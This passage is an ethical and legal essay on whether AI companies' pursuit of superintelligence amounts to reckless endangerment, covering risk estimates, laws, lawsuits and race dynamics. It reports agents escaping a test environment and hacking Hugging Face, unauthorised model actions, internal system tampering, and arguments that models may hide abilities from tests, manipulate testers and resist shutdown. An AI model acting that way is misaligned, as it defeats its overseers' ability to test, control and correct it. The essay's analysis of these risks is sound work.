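The US government made a decision of this kind in July 1945, when it exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Some of the physicists had wondered whether the heat might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Their calculations indicated that it would not. Häggström quotes a report by Emil Konopinski and two colleagues, dated 1946, after the test. It reached the same conclusion but still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

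Accounts differ on how much doubt remained in July 1945 about whether the Trinity test could destroy the world. The novelist Pearl Buck later wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, would have stopped the work if the chance of that had been above about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, maintained that the scientists had already ruled the disaster out, which would mean the test was not much of a gamble. But if Compton's limit was real, a handful of people chose an acceptable risk of extinction for everyone else.

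The project's leaders could not have asked the public without revealing the bomb to their enemies. They also had a serious purpose, since the war with Japan was still killing many people. But Germany, whose rival bomb project many of the scientists had feared, had surrendered two months earlier. No court or regulator reviewed the decision, and no law required anyone to show that the test was safe for the rest of the world. We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. In this respect the scientists were like the man with the empty rifle, although they had worked hard to check whether it was loaded.

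### Laws written for catastrophe

In "Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?" (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues for an offence called postericide, which a person would commit through intentional or reckless systematic conduct fit to bring about the near-extinction of humanity. Like reckless endangerment, it would not require the harm to happen. A law against causing extinction needs this feature because nobody would be left to prosecute the offence afterward.

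Who would be guilty depends largely on what "fit to bring about" means. If the conduct has to be physically capable of causing near-extinction, the Trinity scientists would be innocent whatever they had believed. If a reasonable fear is enough, a court would have to decide how probable extinction must seem, and experts' estimates of that probability may differ by a factor of 100,000. Enforcement would also be limited, because the International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and the United States and China have not joined it. Even so, the proposal would let a court convict an executive before mass deaths had occurred.

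Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires. Their conclusion would support a complaint against a government that failed to regulate AI companies, but it would not make the companies guilty of anything.

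California has a law aimed directly at the companies. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
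- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no maximum level of risk. A company that honestly disclosed a 5% chance of catastrophe and followed its published plan could comply. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, which is much closer to a ban on endangerment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

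### Lawsuits and investigations

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. In their complaint, they cite the companies' own warnings and an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

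The nonprofits' suit against the AI companies is a civil case and doesn't accuse anyone of reckless endangerment. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public health. Judges can order someone to stop a nuisance before it kills anybody, so a nuisance claim fits a complaint about future danger better than a homicide charge would. But private parties can use the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* pointed out the day after the filing that the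 suit only requested an order, so nothing had yet changed for people who use the companies' products.

An earlier case suggests how the companies may respond. Tamlyn Hunt, the critic who compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, asked a federal court in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had itself recommended. Hunt writes in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI called the regulation of AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument has some merit, because a single judge is badly placed to weigh a possible cure for cancer against the risk of ending the world. Hunt answers that Congress and the president had done nothing.

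Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, which ChatGPT allegedly helped the attacker plan. An investigation is not a charge, and this one again began after people had died. In a separate civil suit, Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. After the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

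### Why endangerment law fits new dangers poorly

The Model Penal Code's wording does not limit reckless endangerment to familiar dangers. A prosecutor could argue that releasing a poorly understood AI system is like building a bridge with substandard steel, which would be reckless even if the bridge's design were completely new. The main difficulty would be proving the case.

Jurors know that guns and speeding cars are dangerous because both have killed people. How dangerous they think a new technology is depends on what they compare it to. The prosecutor would describe the system as safety-critical machinery that its makers don't understand, while the company's lawyers would describe it as software and point out that software has never come close to killing everyone. If respected experts' estimates of the risk ranged from one in a million to one in ten, jurors could easily have a reasonable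 doubt about whether the risk was "substantial". In a state where reckless endangerment requires actual danger, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the system could have caused the disaster.

Jurors must also decide whether the company's conduct was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. In a drunk-driving case, they can compare the accused with many careful drivers. If only five companies in the world build the most advanced systems and all take similar risks, however, an accused company can say that it met the standards of its industry and complied with SB 53. This is not a complete defence, since a whole industry could be reckless. But American criminal law must also give people fair warning of what it forbids, and a company could reasonably complain if it first learned from its indictment that normal practice in its industry was a crime.

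Even a conviction might achieve little. The maximum prison sentence for the model offence is one year, and a company can only be fined. The trial would also come after the release. This delay is tolerable for most dangers because survivors can learn from a disaster. American cities tightened their rules on exits after the Cocoanut Grove fire, but human extinction would leave nobody to make such changes.

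Drunk-driving law avoids most of these problems because a prosecutor needs only a breath test. SB 53 also has a measurable threshold, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Researchers can show that crashes become more likely as blood alcohol rises, but nobody has comparable evidence about how the chance of a catastrophe rises with the computing power used to train a model.

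## Whether AI developers fit the description

There is no equivalent of a breath test for judging whether an AI company is reckless, so anyone who calls one reckless has to check how many of the features that make drunk driving wrong also apply to the company. Häggström compares Sam Altman, who was deciding in August 2025 whether OpenAI should release GPT-5, with a taxi driver at a canal bridge who would take a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car to save five minutes.

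Häggström sees three differences between the cases and thinks all of them give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. Finally, the driver asks the passengers before taking the risk, and Altman does not ask the public.

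The lack of consent clearly counts against a release. It is less clear that the unknown odds and the larger stakes do. Not knowing the odds is a reason for caution, but the true risk from GPT-5 might have been one in a billion, in which case releasing it was nothing like jumping the bridge. Larger stakes don't count against a release if the benefits grow in proportion. If a life is valued at $13.7 million, a 1% risk of death costs each person $137,000, whether four people face it or eight billion. Saving five minutes isn't worth that to a passenger, and a better chatbot isn't worth that to most people, but a cure for ageing might be.

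OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's essay, and no catastrophe followed. One safe release is weak evidence that the risk was small. Häggström's conclusion also extends beyond GPT-5, since he thinks it is "morally impermissible" for the leading companies to keep building more powerful AI when they can't offer meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill everyone.

### Why an AI might kill people

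Häggström argues that engineers could in principle build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, since evolution probably hasn't reached the limits of intelligence and thinking doesn't seem to require living cells. He thinks they may do so soon. Unless they also solve the alignment problem, by giving the machine goals that suit humans, it may pursue other goals at our expense. It could endanger people without being hostile to them, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off.

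Companies test their models for such dangers. Under its first safety framework, from 2023, OpenAI rated each model on hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and independent action, and took the worst of the four ratings as the overall risk. Häggström doubts that these tests will work when they matter most. No finite set of tests covers everything users will do with a model. A model clever enough to be dangerous may also be able to hide its abilities. Testers also have to run a model before they know whether it is safe, so a dangerously persuasive one could manipulate them.

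These are good reasons not to conclude that a model is safe just because it passed its tests, but they don't show how likely a disaster is. Most people have relied on insiders' opinions to estimate that.

### What insiders estimate

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a public post. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. This is a claim about what his colleagues consider possible, and it includes no probability.

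Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's head, had spoken of a 25% chance a year earlier. But he was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war that most people survive.

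| Who | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | No figure | AI kills everyone | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | No date |
| Typical machine learning researcher, 2022 | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe | No date |

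The last row comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this figure should be no higher than the one in the table. The respondents can't have had very precise probabilities in mind.

If Hubinger is right, though, everyone on Earth would face roughly the risk of one of Häggström's taxi jumps every year, since a 10% risk over a decade works out to about 1.05% a year if the yearly risk is constant. That is about a hundred times the level at which British regulators consider a yearly risk to a member of the public intolerable.

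The statements show that the people who made them are aware of the danger, but they are weaker evidence of how likely it is. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us," and both he and Amodei signed an open letter that year about the risk of extinction from AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in reply to Coxon that more senior employees are more concerned.

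### People who doubt the estimates

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. Many serious researchers put the probability far lower, some at effectively zero because they don't expect the leap in capability that worries the others.

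In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not treat experts' guesses about the chance of extinction by AI as they would an insurer's or an astronomer's estimate of risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

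People with good records of forecasting other events have also been less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median "superforecaster" gave it 0.38%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 0.38% is about one in 20,000 a year, or half the British threshold for intolerable risk. A 0.38% chance of extinction still amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. The forecasters' low estimate is also less reassuring because most of them thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so that July.

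In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that AI will escape our control, even though they call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. They think its effects on the world will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, may take years to reorganise around a system that took months to build. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proving theorems, and on open-ended tasks where it can't.

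If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, a developer is more like one of many firms introducing a powerful technology over decades than like a driver jumping a bridge. Things would go wrong along the way, but governments would have time to respond. They want to reform institutions for this purpose, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. On this view, a single release rarely has irreversible effects, and stopping development could deprive people of benefits without removing the weaknesses that make them vulnerable.

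One objection is that some harms don't depend on anyone adopting the technology. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without any slow-moving organisation having to install them first. The sceptics can reply that better security, which is the kind of resilience they recommend, would have stopped the agents, and that a break-in is far less serious than extinction.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport draws a similar lesson from the attack, which he treats as typical of what to fear in the near future. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he calls this harm entirely avoidable and notes that large language models are only one kind of AI, alongside systems that study proteins or drive cars. So someone who dismisses talk of extinction may still think the companies reckless, just as a chemical firm can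 be reckless without endangering the world.

The sceptics' beliefs also can't excuse a developer who disagrees with them. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 25% chance of disaster, learns that many well-informed people say zero, and decides that they are as likely to be right as he is. He should then believe the risk is 12.5%. He would need strong reasons to trust their view far more than his own before the risk became small enough to ignore.

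### Today's models and superintelligence

Hubinger's 10% covers everything that every AI company might do in ten years, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses two particular models, Mythos 5 and a more capable successor called Model 2. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers didn't intend, is low. It also says that severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely.

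Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) links the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

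People use "low" for both a one-in-a-million and a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, but the first carries 8,000 expected deaths and the second carries 8 million. A catastrophe could also be far smaller than extinction. Nobody can apply the expected-value test to a "low" rating without a number.

There is also reason to doubt how well Anthropic knows its own safeguards. It found that filters against helping with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company then had another model search about 133 million exchanges and found no clearly malicious use. But Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems are now more likely, and raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons to "low but not negligible".

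Anthropic let outsiders check its reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. This is better than no outside review, but the reviewers relied on the company's account instead of examining its systems directly.

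There is little evidence that releasing a current model carries anything like a 1% risk of killing everyone. The gravest warnings are about systems that companies haven't built yet. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reserves his worries about civilisation for what he calls "powerful AI", which could run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He favours limited rules while people find out whether stronger ones are necessary. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has said publicly that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment.

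So the charge fits the long-term programme better than it fits the latest release. A man might go to a pub intending to drink eight pints and drive home. After one pint he is under the limit and has endangered nobody, but that does not justify his plan. We would judge him less harshly if he had given his keys to the landlord, who would return them only if he passed a breath test.

A company can do something similar by promising in advance to stop if it can't show that its next model is safe. The Next Web reports that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy in February 2026. But Nolan writes that Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, so they can stop temporarily when something alarms them. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

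Selling today's models is also partly connected to the programme, because each release brings in money for the next model and gives competitors a reason to hurry. A rating of how dangerous one model is doesn't account for these effects or for the danger of later models.

### Someone else would build it

The drunk driver does wrong largely because he has an easy alternative. The obvious alternative for AI companies is to wait, and Joe Carlsmith thinks people would be better off if the companies did. In his November 2025 post about joining Anthropic, he put the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he didn't believe its medical and economic benefits currently justified that risk. He thought this was probably true even if one cared only about people alive today, because they would benefit from a delay of at least a few years to make superintelligence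 safer.

This conflicts with some of the results Bostrom gets from his model of life expectancy. But Carlsmith doesn't conclude that Anthropic should close. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else would build superintelligence anyway, and he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm by researching safety, sharing evidence of danger and supporting sensible regulation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He is also wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when that would cripple its business, and says a time may come when it should drop out.

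The philosopher Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) discusses this kind of defence, using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing biological weapons because another scientist would take it if he refused. Glover accepts that it matters whether refusing would change anything, but he warns that people who use this excuse tend to overlook side effects, such as the encouragement they give to others.

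Suppose two friends leave a pub. One has a blood alcohol level of 0.15%, which makes him about twelve times as likely to crash as a sober driver. The other is at 0.08% and about four times as likely. The drunker man gets into the driver's seat, but his friend persuades him to move over and drives instead. If there was no way to stop the journey, the friend has removed two-thirds of the danger, and it would be harsh to condemn him as we condemn an ordinary drunk driver. The excuse fails if he could have stopped the journey, for example by throwing away the keys. The excuse is also suspect if each man is sure that the other is drunker.

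The AI companies are in roughly this last position. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that distrust of DeepMind contributed to the founding of OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and then xAI. Coxon says staff at Anthropic believe no rival will act as responsibly as Anthropic will. They may be right, but the founders of every new company could say the same, and each time the public ended up with another company in the race.

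A firm that joins the race to build advanced AI adds another developer without replacing an existing one. In an online debate about Anthropic, one participant imagined an employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) and 30% if another company does. Someone replied that the employee also has to consider whether Anthropic would build it first, and whether the other companies would then refrain from building their own. The first participant agreed that the benefit isn't simply the 15-point difference.

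The table shows how much these details matter. In the last three rows, the careful firm has a one-in-three chance of winning, and only the winner builds the system.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful firm stays out and its rival builds the system | 30% |
| The careful firm replaces its rival | 15% |
| Both build one, with independent risks | 40.5% |
| They race | 25% |
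| They race, and the pressure raises the rival's risk to 40% | 31.7% |
| They race, and the careful firm's research cuts the rival's risk to 20% | 18.3% |

If both firms would build the system, the careful firm's joining raises the total risk from 30% to 40.5%. Joining would bring the risk below 30% only if the careful firm, by finishing first, prevented the rival's dangerous attempt at least 41% of the time. If only the winner builds, joining helps as long as competitive pressure doesn't push the rival's risk above 37.5%. Two employees could therefore agree that the careful firm's risk is 15% and the rival's is 30%, yet disagree about whether their company should exist, if one thinks it makes rivals hastier and the other thinks it makes them more careful.

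People in the debate disagreed about how replaceable the companies are. One thought that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the technology might arrive five to ten years later, because nobody else is pursuing it as effectively. Another doubted that Anthropic's departure alone would much affect the others. Both could be right, since one company leaving may make little difference even if all three stopping together would delay the technology by years.

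That is why Häggström compares the companies to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each gains by cheating. He accepts that fear of rivals explains the companies' behaviour but denies that it excuses them. Carlsmith answers that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a careful company that held back wouldn't be taking part in a joint decision to stop. This is a fair reply to a demand that one company withdraw alone, but it gives no company a reason to refuse a halt that binds everyone, and Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should be ready to support one of the right kind.

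The defence therefore depends partly on how hard a company tries to end the race. The less drunk of the two friends has a good excuse for driving only if he first tried to make sure neither of them drove. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said he favours voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules for all the companies. If OpenAI lobbied hard for such rules, it would have a better claim to be trapped in the race than a company that lobbied against them.

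These arguments would not persuade the farmer who has never used a chatbot. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Mikhail Samin asks what good it does if Anthropic develops a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. If the replaceability defence succeeds, it shows that the farmer is in less danger than he would otherwise be, but not that the danger is acceptable or that he has no complaint against the companies as a group.

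### People who work for the companies

In another online discussion, about Anthropic's safety plans, an AI safety researcher suspected that the company was responsible for more than a million expected deaths among people now alive. The researcher thought its AI might kill billions of people while taking power, or that thieves might steal its methods or models and cause a disaster or a war. If that is right, anyone who thinks risking causing harm is especially wrong has a reason not to work there.

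A million expected deaths equals a one-in-8,000 chance of killing everyone, so the figure is small compared with Hubinger's. Another participant replied that this was just the paralysis argument, which would rule out almost anything. The researcher thought the argument was somewhat stronger than that here. The other participant came to think it was weaker, because most employees only take part in a process that might cause deaths and don't cause them directly.

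The paralysis reply isn't convincing. If a company has 5,000 employees, each employee's equal share of a million expected deaths is 200. By Levitt and Porter's figures, someone who drives sober for 13,000 miles a year over fifty years causes about 0.005 expected deaths, or 1/40,000 as many. A rule against causing 200 expected deaths would still allow people to drive, cook and do almost any other job.

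Assigning an equal share to everyone who takes part, though, ignores how much control each person has over the process. If a cook resigns, the company hires another and nothing else changes, but a gifted researcher is harder to replace. One participant in the debate about Anthropic argued that small groups made many of the breakthroughs in AI, often by pursuing ideas that were unpopular at the time, and that progress would have been much slower without them.

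But employees can't excuse themselves just by saying that their own contributions are too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit now makes a perceptible difference to anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

Some employees accept that they contribute to the danger and hope to reduce it from inside. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, considers whether a moral rule forbids helping a company with an 80% chance of ending the world to beat one with a 90% chance. He suggests that we shouldn't do things that would be bad if everyone did them, unless others already do them and abstaining would leave us defenceless. Ukraine may therefore keep an army, even though the world would be better without armies. He decides that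 people who support the more careful companies aren't breaking such a rule. But he notes that his reasoning would also permit someone to become a concentration camp guard if they would be slightly less brutal than the other guards.

The guard helps with murders that are certain to happen, while the employee helps with a project that might kill everyone or might cure cancer. This makes the employee more like someone who works for a reckless driver, and it means his beliefs about the risk matter. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that such a rule applies only to people who think the company is fairly likely to cause great harm. On this view, an engineer who agrees with Newport about superintelligence could work on it without a special justification, but one who agrees with Hubinger would need one.

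As with Clifford's shipowner, we should ask how the engineer came to hold a belief that suits him. Many employees own shares in companies that investors may soon value at $1 trillion or more. Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being and acknowledged that they would lose value if the company sacrificed profit for safety. He published his estimate of the danger before he joined, which at least makes it easier for others to notice if his views change.

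Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He had worked on making models more capable, so by leaving he stopped adding to the danger he feared. Deciding whether to leave is harder for people who test models for that danger. They may protect the public better by staying if their company would hold back a model they refused to approve. But if it would release the model anyway, their main effect may be to make the release look safer than it is.
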